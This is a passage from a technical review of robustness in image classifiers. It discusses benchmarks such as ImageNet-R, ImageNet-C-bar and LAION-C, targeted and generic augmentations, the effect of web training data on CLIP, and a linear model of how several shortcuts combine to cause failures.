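Taori and colleagues then added ImageNet-R and the new models to their collection. On ImageNet-R, a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness (accuracy beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts) of 10.2 points, and a larger network, ResNeXt-101, trained the same way had 11.2. The ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 75.8%, so nearly all of its 10.7-point gain on ImageNet-R counts as robustness. This is a success on a natural shift by the standard Taori and colleagues had set, which requires both effective and relative robustness.

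The same two networks have almost no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (0.25 and −0.08), and Taori and colleagues found no benefit on ObjectNet either. Yet on ImageNet-C these networks scored 13.2 and 14.2, the highest values in the collection apart from some adversarially trained models with low ordinary accuracy. An ImageNet-C score of about 14 thus went with a gain of about 10 points on renditions and none on newly collected photographs. These results support both defenders of artificial tests, who can cite the renditions, and critics, who can cite the photographs.

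(DeepAugment alone did somewhat better on ImageNetV2, at 0.73, while three ordinary ResNet-50s in the list range from −0.77 to −0.36. Adding AugMix lowered error on renditions further but reduced this small advantage.)

An adversarially trained model with denoising layers, which clean up the network's internal signals, had a still higher effective robustness on ImageNet-R, at 22.7 points. Its relative robustness was 5.7 points, so it classified more renditions correctly than the model it came from. But it lost accuracy on ordinary images. The two models of this kind in Taori and colleagues' list score 65% and 68% on ImageNet, against 79.9% for the ResNeXt-101 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. Adversarial training doesn't reliably help on renditions either, since Hendrycks and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 did worse on ImageNet-R than the ordinary one.

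An EfficientNet trained with AdvProp, which mixes adversarial examples with clean images, classified 57.8% of renditions correctly, the most of any model without extra training data. Its effective robustness was only 7.5 points because EfficientNets are more accurate to begin with. It is still a better choice for classifying drawings than the model with an effective robustness of 22.7 points.

Some models trained on much more data did better than all of these, with an effective robustness of up to 29.1 points. Taori and colleagues cautioned that a billion Instagram pictures may well include paintings and cartoons, in which case the test is no longer a shift for those models. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested this for CLIP, a model that learns from web images and their captions. When trained only on natural photographs filtered from a web collection, CLIP kept its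 effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, but lost much of it on renditions. A high ImageNet-R score for a web-trained model therefore partly reflects what was in its training data. DeepAugment's gain is smaller but harder to explain this way, because its training images all came from ImageNet.

### Nineteen methods on six datasets

In a larger DeepMind experiment, *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained more than 85,000 models to test 19 methods on six datasets. They class four as synthetic: dSprites, MPI3D, SmallNORB and Shapes3D, which show simple shapes or objects varied in controlled ways. The two real ones are Camelyon17, with tissue slides from several hospitals, and iWildCam, with camera-trap photographs from many locations.

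In each dataset they chose a label and one other attribute, and created three kinds of shift. In dSprites, for example, the label could be shape and the other attribute colour. The training images might then contain mostly blue ellipses and red hearts, which makes colour a shortcut for predicting shape. They might instead contain only a handful of red shapes, or none at all. In the test images, every combination of shape and colour is equally common.

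Wiles and colleagues found large gains over ordinary training in many cases, especially from pretraining on ImageNet and from augmentation. This contradicted an earlier comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, which found that no method clearly beat ordinary training. Still, no method was best in every case. CycleGAN, a network that learns to redraw an image with a different value of an attribute, did best when the training data contained a shortcut, while pretraining did best when some attribute values had few examples.

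Those rankings average over all six datasets, four of them synthetic, so they favour whatever works on synthetic data. In the separate results for values missing from training, pretraining was best on the synthetic datasets but on neither of the real ones. On Camelyon17, augmentation and DANN, a method that trains a network to ignore which hospital a slide came from, did best. On iWildCam, two other architectures did best, a vision transformer and a plain multilayer network. Choosing a method from the synthetic results alone would have missed the best option on both real datasets, although two is a small sample.

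The shared design also hides that one attribute in the real datasets can combine several properties. Colour in dSprites is a single property, but the changing attribute in Camelyon17 is the hospital, and moving to another hospital can alter the staining, the equipment and the mix of patients together.

Even within one artificial dataset, the choice of factor can determine the result. In dSprites, every method generalizes perfectly when the task is to name the colour of new shapes, but not when it is to name the shape of objects in new colours.

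Augmentation helped most when it imitated a property that really varied. Random colour changes were essential on Shapes3D and MPI3D but lowered performance on Camelyon17. Wiles and colleagues recommend augmentations that match the expected variation, but say they know of no way to find these without trying many combinations.

### Aiming the change at what differs

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, offer an account of why the match matters. They call each source of data, such as one camera or one hospital, a domain, and treat an input *x* as a combination of four kinds of feature:

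$$x = f(o,\ n,\ h,\ s)$$

In a camera-trap picture, *o* is the animal, and *n* is variation unrelated to the camera or the species, such as which way the animal faces. The other two variables depend on the camera. The habitat, *h*, is a valid clue to the species at any camera, because wild elephants live in Kenyan savanna and not in Guatemalan forest. The other details of the scene, *s*, such as whether there are two trees or three, don't help identify the species at any other camera.

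The trouble is that a model sees only a limited number of cameras. If the one with three trees happens to photograph many elephants, three trees will predict elephants in training. More pictures from the same cameras will not remove this coincidence, though pictures from more cameras would. A targeted augmentation removes it artificially by replacing only the misleading feature with a random one:

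$$A(x) = f(o,\ n,\ h,\ s')$$

Generic augmentations, such as flipping the picture, change *n* but leave the coincidence in place. Randomizing everything that depends on the camera removes the coincidence but also discards the habitat. Gao and colleagues proved that, for a simple linear model, targeted augmentations lower the expected error in new domains, while the other two approaches leave it high.

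They then designed one such augmentation for each of three real datasets. For iWildCam, they pasted each animal onto backgrounds from other cameras that had also recorded its species, which changes the trees but roughly keeps the habitat. This raised the best score from 33.3% to 36.5%. For bird calls, pasting the calls into other recordings from the same region raised the best score from 31.8% to 37.8%. On Camelyon17, varying the colours of the two dyes used on tissue slides raised it from 75.3% to 90.5%.

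Hospitals differ in how they stain tissue, and the augmentation that helped on Camelyon17 changed colour in the way that staining does. By contrast, Wiles and colleagues found that random colour changes hurt performance on the same dataset. The experiments differ in other ways, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that "colour" is too broad a description of the factor.

Both groups' results fit the claim that an artificial training change is more likely to help on real data when it alters the same property that sets that data apart from the training set. This claim is narrower than either side's slogan. The artificial and real changes need not look alike. DeepAugment's pictures do not look like paintings, but both break the usual link between an object and its texture. Similar appearance is also an unreliable guide, since Agnihotri and colleagues found that artificial frost predicted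 performance in real fog better than artificial fog did.

That makes the claim easy to abuse, since anyone can find a resemblance after a method has worked. Gao and colleagues' experiments are better evidence than most because the researchers used knowledge of the domain to choose what to randomize. But the stain augmentation came from earlier work on tissue slides, so the prediction that it would help was not entirely new.

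### Tests since 2025

An experiment with generated images further supports the claim. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to draw ImageNet objects in 14 conditions. Eight are styles inspired by ImageNet-R, including cartoon, sketch, sculpture and tattoo, and six are kinds of bad weather or dust. They then continued training a ResNet-50 on an equal mix of generated and ImageNet images. Its accuracy on the real ImageNet-R rose from 27.3% to 37.6%, but its ordinary accuracy fell from 80.2% to 78.1%.

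This gain is about as large as the one from DeepAugment with AugMix, and it came from pictures made to resemble the target. But no comparison network was trained on generated pictures without the matching styles, so resemblance may not explain the whole gain. The generator had also learned from a large collection of existing images, so the classifier probably gained some knowledge of real paintings and cartoons through the generated pictures, much as CLIP did from its own training images.

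Results from another task are more mixed. *Towards Robust Semantic Correspondence* (2025) studies models that match points between two pictures of similar objects, such as the left ears of two cats. On photographs with natural faults, the baseline scored 62.75. Three general-purpose augmentations lowered the score: AugMix to 61.02, RandAugment to 62.01 and AutoAugment to 57.53. A version of AugMix adapted to the task and combined with another augmentation, GeoAug, reached 64.34, and the full proposed method reached 64.54. The same methods came first on artificial and natural faults, which the paper presents as proof that its artificial benchmark is reliable. But the gain on natural faults is under two points, and without clean versions of the faulty photographs, there is no way to tell how much of it comes from robustness and how much from better matching in general.

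*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) offers a rival explanation that does not depend on resemblance between the training and test images. It argues that augmentations help broadly if the images they produce include some very close to the originals, because such training leads to a flat minimum, a solution whose error barely rises when the network's weights change slightly. Every augmentation with this property beat ordinary training in overall robustness, across corruptions, adversarial attacks and changes of domain such as from photographs to sketches. Flat minima could explain why DeepAugment helped with pictures so unlike its own, but they explain less well why augmentation failed on French shopfronts. An overall score can also rise even if robustness to one kind of shift does not improve.

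Researchers could separate the two explanations by training the same model with and without the augmentations that match the shift. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) does this for a system that spots faulty items in photographs. One version trains with zoom and brightness changes like those in the test, and the other trains without them. The study bases its conclusions about robustness on the version trained without them, because the other version's robustness could come from the overlap between training and test. However, the two test changes are themselves perturbations, so the same comparison on a natural shift would test the narrower claim more directly.

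## Testing with perturbations that methods and models have not met

An augmentation can prepare a network for a test corruption even if its designers deliberately left that corruption out. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie showed this in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) with a small experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories. They trained several networks, each with one type of simple edit, and tested them on motion blur, which none had seen in training. Training on geometric edits helped a lot, but training on colour edits did not help. The training procedure overlaid several edited copies of each picture, and slightly shifted copies laid on top of one another look like motion blur.

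If augmentations work because their output looks like the benchmark's corruptions, their gains should shrink on corruptions that look different. Testing this required a way to measure how closely augmentations resemble corruptions.

### The Minimal Sample Distance

Comparing pixels would not work, because two kinds of noise can look alike to a person and still differ at every pixel. Mintun and colleagues instead compared how image changes affect a neural network trained without any of the augmentations under study. The calculation has four steps:

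1. Pass an image *x* through the network and record the values in its last hidden layer. Call this list of numbers $\hat f(x)$.
2. Apply a transform *t*, such as a particular blur, to 100 images, and average the change it makes to those numbers. The result, *f*(*t*), is the transform's position in a feature space.
3. A corruption such as motion blur varies at random, so take 100 examples of it and average their positions to find its centre.
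4. Draw 100,000 random transforms from the augmentation scheme and find the one closest to that centre.

The distance from this closest transform to the centre is the Minimal Sample Distance (MSD). With $p_a$ for the augmentation scheme, $\mathbb{A}$ for the transforms drawn from it and $p_c$ for the corruption,

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\right], \qquad d_{\mathrm{MSD}}(p_a,p_c)=\min_{a\in\mathbb{A}}\left\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_c}[f(c)]\right\rVert$$

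Suppose the feature space is a line and the corruption's centre is at 0. One scheme produces transforms at 1, 9 and 11, and another produces them at 4, 5 and 6. The second scheme is closer on average (5 against 7), but the first has the smaller MSD (1 against 4).

The measure uses the closest transform because networks learn well from rare examples. When the researchers trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained that noise. The distance between averages grew steadily over the same range, so it predicted error poorly.

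They then trained a network with each of the 512 possible combinations of nine simple edits. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between MSD and error was above 0.6. It reached 0.90 for impulse noise but was only 0.27 for brightness and 0.33 for JPEG compression.

A scheme with more transforms will usually contain something close to any given corruption, so breadth might explain part of the correlation. Another of their experiments helps address this by training on fixed-size selections of AugMix's transforms. About 100 transforms chosen for closeness to the test corruptions did slightly better than the whole of AugMix, while choosing the most distant ones lowered accuracy by about five points.

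### A corruption set unlike ImageNet-C

The team also built a second benchmark, called ImageNet-C-bar. They adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise generators found online, keeping the pictures recognizable to people. They then drew 100,000 candidate sets of ten corruptions, with severities chosen so that an ordinary network made about as many errors as on ImageNet-C. They measured how far each set was from ImageNet-C and kept the ten corruptions that contributed most to the distance. These include sparkles, a checkerboard of blank squares, concentric waves and several unusual kinds of noise. The researchers fixed this procedure before looking at any augmentation's results, so they could not have chosen corruptions to make a particular method look bad.

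The table shows error rates for a ResNet-50 on both sets, in percent, and each method's gain over ordinary training in percentage points.

| Training | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, new set | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, new set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
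| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

(ANT and both DeepAugment networks came ready-made with different training settings, so their gains are approximate.)

The total of the seven gains fell by a little more than half. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to a square patch of each picture, lost almost all of its advantage. On ImageNet-C it was level with AugMix and nearly six points better than AutoAugment, but on the new set it was worse than both. Patch Gaussian again lost more than AugMix on CIFAR-10, where its gain fell from 10.0 to 3.3 points and AugMix's fell from 15.9 to 11.1.

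The new set is not simply harder than ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks whose robustness comes mainly from something other than augmentation, such as architecture or more training data. Three did 2.3 to 3.4 points better on the new set than on ImageNet-C, one did equally well, and one did 1.1 points worse.

Much of the remaining gain came from one or two corruptions. Every method helped with blue noise, which looks rather like the impulse noise in ImageNet-C, and the researchers suspect that their measure overstated its distance from that benchmark. Without blue noise and the checkerboard, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian had error rates of 57.3% and 57.2%, against 57.4% for ordinary training, while AugMix was still about three points better than ordinary training. Even the strongest combination, DeepAugment with AugMix, cut error by 31 points on single-frequency noise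 but by only 2.4 on inverse sparkles.

These losses are probably larger than a typical user would see, because the researchers deliberately chose corruptions farther from ImageNet-C than a random corruption would usually be. The broader augmentations kept more than half of their gains, so robustness to tested perturbations does extend to untested ones, but how far it extends can't be predicted from the original score.

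### How a public test list shapes training methods

Developers know ImageNet-C's fifteen corruptions and generally keep them out of their augmentations, as its makers asked. Even so, scores can rise faster than robustness to new corruptions. If a developer tries twenty augmentations and publishes the one with the best ImageNet-C score, it will tend to resemble several of the fifteen corruptions, even if the developer never thought about resemblance. Publication has the same effect across the field, since methods that score badly are less likely to be published.

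Mintun and colleagues treat augmentations as training examples and corruptions as test examples, as in an ordinary learning problem. By that standard the datasets are tiny, with around ten basic augmentations and fifteen corruptions. They recommend holding back a set of dissimilar corruptions for the final test. ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions are too similar to the main fifteen for this.

Some later work follows this advice. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) reports scores on both the original corruptions and the dissimilar ones, and its noise augmentation excludes any noise found in the test sets. However, the dissimilar set has been public since 2021, so developers can now choose methods that score well on it too.

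### Drawings and blur in web-scale training data

The augmentations used in training are known, but nobody has a full list of what is in the hundreds of millions of web images that many current vision models learn from. Taori and colleagues' caution about paintings and cartoons in Instagram pictures applies to corruption tests too, because the web also contains many blurred and heavily compressed photographs. Controlled program-synthesis tests avoid this problem because the researchers generate the training data themselves.

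Removing the test shift from the training data and training again can show how much this matters. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) did this for CLIP in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They started with about 200 million web images plus ImageNet's training set, and removed 8.3 million images that were more similar to a picture in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, than anything in ImageNet was. CLIP's accuracy on the drawings fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained on ImageNet alone, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to reach about 14%. They concluded that similar training images were not the main reason for CLIP's success.

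A year later, largely the same group reached a different conclusion in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. The first experiment had removed close matches to the test images but left most other drawings in place. The group found that at least 6.4% of the images in its most heavily pruned collection were still renditions, such as drawings, compared with 7.9% before pruning. In ImageNet, at least 0.4% of images are renditions.

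So they tried to remove the whole style. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand, mostly by whether they had fine texture, and trained classifiers to recognize natural photographs and renditions. With strict thresholds, the classifiers selected 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also removed misplaced pictures from the test sets. The table gives CLIP's average accuracy on these cleaned test sets after training on 57 million images of different kinds.

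| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced with renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web sample | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training set contained none. The ratio between the natural-only and random-sample results was similar for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images. In the middle row, putting renditions back was enough to restore the score. This matters because strict filtering also discards many ambiguous images, and losing those might have caused the fall.

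The two studies are compatible. CLIP needs many training pictures in the same style as the test pictures, but they don't have to be near-copies. Natural photographs help somewhat, since a model trained on more of them needs fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) similarly found that training on more varied styles improves accuracy on an unseen style, but accuracy remains below that of models trained on similar pictures. Clip art was the most helpful training style for recognizing sketches, and sketches were the most helpful for recognizing clip art, which fits Mintun and colleagues' account of augmentations.

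Pretraining can also affect how researchers judge later robustness interventions. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) divided the test images of five benchmarks by how well the pretrained CLIP already matched each image to its correct label. CLIPood, a leading method that keeps a model close to the original CLIP during further training, scored 84.7% on the well-matched images and 57.1% on the rest. Some of the remaining images are hard even with training on the test domain itself, since a model trained that way, used as an upper bound, also fell from 91.0% to 75.8%. But CLIPood trailed that model by 6 points on the well-matched images and by 19 on the rest.

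Teterwak and colleagues infer that current methods mostly exploit pretraining and learn few new features, but their results are more favorable to the methods than that. CLIPood beat ordinary training by 13.6 points on the well-matched images and by 10.1 points on the poorly matched ones, so it kept most of its advantage. However, a combination of two older methods did equally well on the poorly matched images (57.2%), so CLIPood's lead on the full benchmarks was not progress on the images that pretraining had left unsolved.

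### LAION-C: new distortions for web-trained models

Researchers can also keep the training data unchanged and invent distortions that are unlikely to appear in it. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) applies six such distortions, each at five strengths, to 4,368 ImageNet pictures in 16 broad categories such as dog, boat and chair. It is named after LAION, a family of web-image collections used to train many vision models.

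They tested 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were leading general-purpose models in 2024. They also tested 19 people in a laboratory, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a category. The table compares the best model overall, EVA-G, with a ResNet-50 and the human participants. Figures are the percentage of correct answers, and guessing would give about 6%.

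| Distortion | EVA-G | ResNet-50 | Best person | Average person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mosaic of small pictures | 48.8 | 28.0 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Picture redrawn in vertical lines | 53.6 | 18.8 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Glitches (shifted strips and colours) | 70.8 | 20.8 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 97.2 | 23.4 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Overlaid geometric shapes | 81.0 | 21.2 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
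| Stickers cut from other pictures | 53.4 | 7.0 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
| Average | 67.5 | 19.9 | 55.2 | 47.0 |

(Each participant seems to have seen only two distortions, so the best person's average combines several people.)

GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 50.2%, both better than the average person. A few years earlier, people had clearly outperformed the best models on distorted images. EVA-G and ResNet-50 differ by almost 48 points on this test, but by only 8.6 points in ordinary ImageNet accuracy (89.8% against 81.2%). Part of the progress in robustness is therefore real, because it extends to strange distortions that developers could not have targeted.

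The size of that part depends on whether the distortions are new to the models. Li and colleagues easily found web images resembling ImageNet-C's corruptions, and LAION-C is further from LAION than ImageNet-C is (about 70 against 40) on a standard measure of distance between image collections. They also count LAION-C's difficulty as evidence that its distortions are new, but this evidence is weaker because they had selected distortions that were hard for models.

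The perturbations may also be less new to some models because of how they were trained. EVA-G learned partly by filling in hidden parts of pictures, which is good preparation for pictures covered in stickers. Among the image classifiers with full published results, the four best on stickers all had this kind of training. But two of those four, both versions of BEiT, scored under 12% on geometric shapes, so the training did not prepare them for every obstruction. At full strength, the stickers and shapes cover over 90% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models then identify the category from the background. That shortcut would fail if the background changed too.

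More web data did not always help with these distortions. A vision transformer pretrained on two billion LAION images scored 36.4%, while one of similar size pretrained on the much smaller full ImageNet collection scored 47.1%. Their ordinary accuracies were almost identical (85.4% and 85.5%). The two models split images into patches of different sizes, so the comparison isn't clean, but the result is what one would expect if web data mainly help with shifts that the web contains.

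The older benchmark still has some use. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks (Kendall's tau) was 0.66, so they put roughly five out of six pairs of models in the same order. Some of this agreement probably arises because the scores are not corrected for ordinary accuracy.

LAION-C could also lose its value quickly. When Li and colleagues trained one model on pictures with the six distortions, its average score rose from 57% to 88%. They did this to show that the pictures still contained enough information to classify them, and they ask others not to train on the benchmark.

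A model can match human accuracy without seeing as people do. On LAION-C, models and people tended to get different pictures wrong, but each picture had only one human answer, so we can't tell how often two people would have agreed. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison on an earlier collection of distorted images and finds that no model's errors agreed with people's as closely as people's errors agreed with each other's. People were also often more accurate than models under strong blur, so whether models now beat people depends on the distortion and its strength.

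### Results from 2026

Newer models still lose accuracy on common corruptions, even though their training data includes them. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested models that answer questions about images, from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families, in 133 corrupted settings. Mild frosted-glass blur lowered accuracy on one set of questions by about 8 points on average. The largest drops, of up to 34 points, came from resampling and geometric distortions, including the elastic distortion that has been in ImageNet-C since 2019. Perhaps these effects are rare on the web, unlike ordinary blur or compression. If so, ImageNet-C now mixes familiar and unfamiliar corruptions, and its average score hides the difference between them.

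But familiarity isn't a complete explanation. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday edit, such as JPEG compression and brightness changes. Although these edits are common online, they changed the models' internal representations of images enough to lower accuracy on downstream tasks. Extra training for reasoning does not seem to help. In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026), models with such training kept about the same share of their clean accuracy under corruption as the models they came from.

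The most direct recent evidence in favour of artificial tests concerns individual images. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 44 classifiers on artificially corrupted versions of each picture, then on photographs of the same picture displayed on a screen or in print. For each classifier, they ranked the pictures it had got right by its average confidence in the correct answer under corruption. Under mild conditions, the fifth of pictures with the lowest confidence contained 67% of the failures on screen and 45% of those in print. When pictures were ranked by confidence on the clean version instead, the lowest fifth contained 58% and 36%. A random fifth would contain about 20%.

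Responses to tested perturbations thus contain some information about untested physical ones that the clean picture does not provide. Wei and colleagues use this information to decide which pictures to photograph first when physical testing is expensive. This task differs from predicting which training method will be most robust, and it does not require developers to avoid methods that suit the test.

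## Why a model can pass each test singly and fail them together

In Alavi's mathematical model, two shortcuts can together outweigh the genuine feature even if neither could alone. This can happen even when the shortcuts don't interact and their effects simply add.

### Adding up the clues

If we add a watermark to the Waterbirds task that is more common on pictures of one kind of bird, the classifier has two shortcuts, the background and the watermark, alongside the core feature, the bird itself. In any picture, each of these three clues points to either the right label or the wrong one. The classifier is linear, so it multiplies each clue by a fixed weight, adds the results and chooses a label by whether the total is positive or negative.

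How much a clue counts is its salience, *s*. If a clue points to the right label in a share *p* of the training pictures, ordinary training on plenty of data gives it a salience of

$$s=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A clue that is right 82% of the time has a salience of about 1.5, and one that is right 95% of the time has a salience of about 2.9. Now take a picture in which the bird is clear but some shortcuts are reversed, meaning that they point to the wrong label. With $s_c$ for the salience of the core, the margin in favour of the right label is

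$$M = s_c+\sum_{\text{right shortcuts}} s_j-\sum_{\text{reversed shortcuts}} s_j$$

The classifier is correct exactly when *M* is above zero. The proof relies on this kind of training recovering the true odds of each label when data is unlimited. If the clues are independent among pictures with the same label, each clue multiplies the odds by its own factor, so the logarithms of these factors add.

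Suppose the core has a salience of 2 and each shortcut has a salience of 1.5. When both shortcuts match the correct label, the margin is 2 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 5. With one reversed, it is 2 + 1.5 − 1.5 = 2, and with both reversed, it is 2 − 1.5 − 1.5 = −1. The classifier therefore gets every picture right when only the background or only the watermark is reversed, but gets every picture wrong when both are.

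This is not a freak result of the chosen numbers. If two shortcuts are equally strong, reversing one merely cancels the other, which leaves the salience of the core. The classifier therefore passes both single tests however weak the core is. In general, with *S* for the total salience of the shortcuts and $s_{\max}$ for that of the strongest one, a classifier passes every single test and fails the joint one when

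$$s_{\max}<\frac{s_c+S}{2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad s_c\le S$$

Adding more shortcuts can make the single tests look even better. If the core feature and eight shortcuts each contribute 1 to the margin, reversing one shortcut leaves a margin of 7. The classifier fails only when at least five shortcuts are reversed, so testing every pair of factors would not reveal the problem either.

The same rule holds even when the core, like the shortcuts, is right in every training picture. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step during training, then approaches the solution that separates the two classes by the widest gap. That solution uses every available clue. Salience here is the square of a feature's size in the input, so a large background can count for more than a small bird.

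### Removing one shortcut can break another case

Many robustness interventions target one shortcut. For example, a developer might give every training bird a random background. The background then predicts the correct label only half the time, so its salience is ln 1 = 0 and it contributes nothing to the margin. Alavi calls a shortcut "covered" if the training data randomize it this way.

The table gives the margins for a classifier with a core of 1, a background of 2 and a watermark of 1.5.

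| Picture | Nothing covered | Background covered | Both covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither shortcut reversed | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Only the background reversed | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Only the watermark reversed | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Both reversed | −2.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Before the intervention, the classifier passes both single tests. Covering the background makes it fail the watermark test. The bird (1) and the correct background (2) had together outweighed the misleading watermark (1.5). With the background covered, the watermark outweighs the bird, even though the classifier relies on the watermark no more than before.

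Covering a shortcut of salience *s* lowers the margin by *s* in every case where that shortcut was right. A case therefore goes from correct to wrong exactly when its margin was above zero but no larger than *s* (a margin of zero counts as an error). This accounts precisely for the pattern that *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* is named after, in which suppressing one shortcut seems to bring up another.

In the worst case, by contrast, every uncovered shortcut is reversed, and the margin is the core minus the sum of those shortcuts. Covering one of them removes a subtracted term, so the margin always rises, here from −2.5 to −0.5. Worst-group accuracy therefore can't fall as coverage grows.

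It need not rise either. In the table it is zero both before and after the background is covered, and the classifier then fails in two cases instead of one. Covering the background still brings the classifier much closer to handling every case, and it handles them all once the watermark is covered too. A researcher who ran only the single tests would conclude that covering the background had done harm.

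### When covering some shortcuts is enough

A developer does not always have to find every shortcut. The classifier gets all combinations right if the core outweighs the sum of the shortcuts that remain:

$$s_c>\sum_{\text{uncovered}} s_j$$

In the first example, with a core of 2 and two shortcuts of 1.5, covering either shortcut satisfies the condition. The quickest way to satisfy it in general is to cover the strongest shortcuts first. With a core of 2 and shortcuts of 3, 1 and 0.5, covering only the strongest is enough, because the other two total 1.5, which is less than the core. Covering those two instead would leave the shortcut of 3, which is more than the core.

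An earlier study, *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification and removal*, reached a related conclusion for training data with many extra labels, some of which mark possible shortcuts. It found that a small sufficient set of shortcuts can be identified, and that using this set makes better use of limited data.

Partial coverage does leave less room for mistakes in the edits. An automatic editor that replaces backgrounds will sometimes damage or replace the bird as well while the old label stays in place. Such errors make the core less reliable in training. If *δ* is the share of edited pictures with this fault, Alavi proves that the classifier still gets every combination right only if

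$$\delta<\frac{p-\sigma(R)}{2p-1},\qquad \sigma(R)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-R}}$$

where *p* is how often the core was right before editing and *R* is the total salience of the uncovered shortcuts. For a core of 2 and one remaining shortcut of 1.5, the limit is about 8% of edits. With both shortcuts covered, it is 50%.

### Counting changed predictions

A researcher can test which shortcuts a model uses by editing one factor at a time and counting how many predictions change. This method can miss redundant shortcuts. Alavi gives the example of a classifier in which the core feature contributes 1 to the margin and two shortcuts contribute 0.8 each, and all three indicate the correct label in every available picture. The margin starts at 2.6 and falls to 1 when either shortcut is reversed, so no prediction changes and the classifier seems to use neither. Reversing both lowers the margin to −0.6, which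 makes the predictions wrong.

Counting changed predictions works better when some of the available pictures already have one shortcut reversed, because editing the other shortcut in those pictures does change predictions. But such pictures are rare when shortcuts are strong. In three of Alavi's five runs with eight artificial shortcuts, this method found none of the shortcuts.

Measuring the change in margin solves the problem. Each edit in the example lowers the margin by 1.6, which shows that the classifier uses both shortcuts. Subtracting both drops from 2.6 gives the correct joint result of −0.6. Single-factor tests can therefore contain the information needed to predict a joint failure, but reporting only accuracy leaves it out. The calculation assumes that the effects add up in the model under test.

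### Why a guarantee for single edits does not cover combinations

Single-factor tests can also support a formal guarantee. An edited picture can be misclassified only if the classifier was already wrong about the original or the edit changed its prediction. The error rate after any one type of edit is therefore at most the ordinary error rate plus the share of predictions that the edit changes. (Alavi's full version adds allowances for sampling error and for edits that alter the true label.)

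Suppose a model's ordinary error rate is 2%, background edits change 1% of its predictions, and watermark edits change 3%. Its error rate is then at most 5% on pictures with only one of these edits. The same limit holds for any mix of these pictures, such as half with a new background and half with a new watermark, but not for pictures with both edits.

Adding the two rates does not guarantee an error of at most 6% for the combination. The 3% describes watermark edits to original pictures, and those edits may have a very different effect on pictures whose background has already changed. In the first example, reversing the watermark changes no predictions if the background is right and all of them if the background is also reversed.

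Guarantees do extend to some weaker combinations. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove that a linear classifier that withstands either of two kinds of noise at full strength also withstands a mixture in which each is scaled down, for example to half strength. If one kind can lower a margin by at most 4 and the other by at most 3, half of each can lower it by at most 3.5, which is less than the first kind can alone. The result does not cover both kinds at full strength, which could lower the margin by 7.

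Even the weaker guarantee fails for other pairs. In the simple dataset that Tramèr and Boneh analyse, mixing noise with a small rotation or shift of the image makes a stronger attack on a linear classifier than either one alone, even though both are scaled down in the mix. This is probably because halving the range of a shift does not halve its effect, since even a small shift can move an important feature to a place where the classifier gives it little weight.

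They also show that it may be impossible for a single model to score well on two tests. Their dataset has one strong feature and many weak ones. A small change to every feature at once can make the weak ones point to the wrong answer, while a large change to a single feature can do the same to the strong one. A classifier can withstand the first attack by using the strong feature, or the second by using the weak ones. But no classifier can get its average error across the two attacks below 50%, the error rate of always giving the same answer. Record scores set by different models on separate tests therefore do not imply that one model could achieve them all.

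### Why ordinary data cannot show which feature is stable

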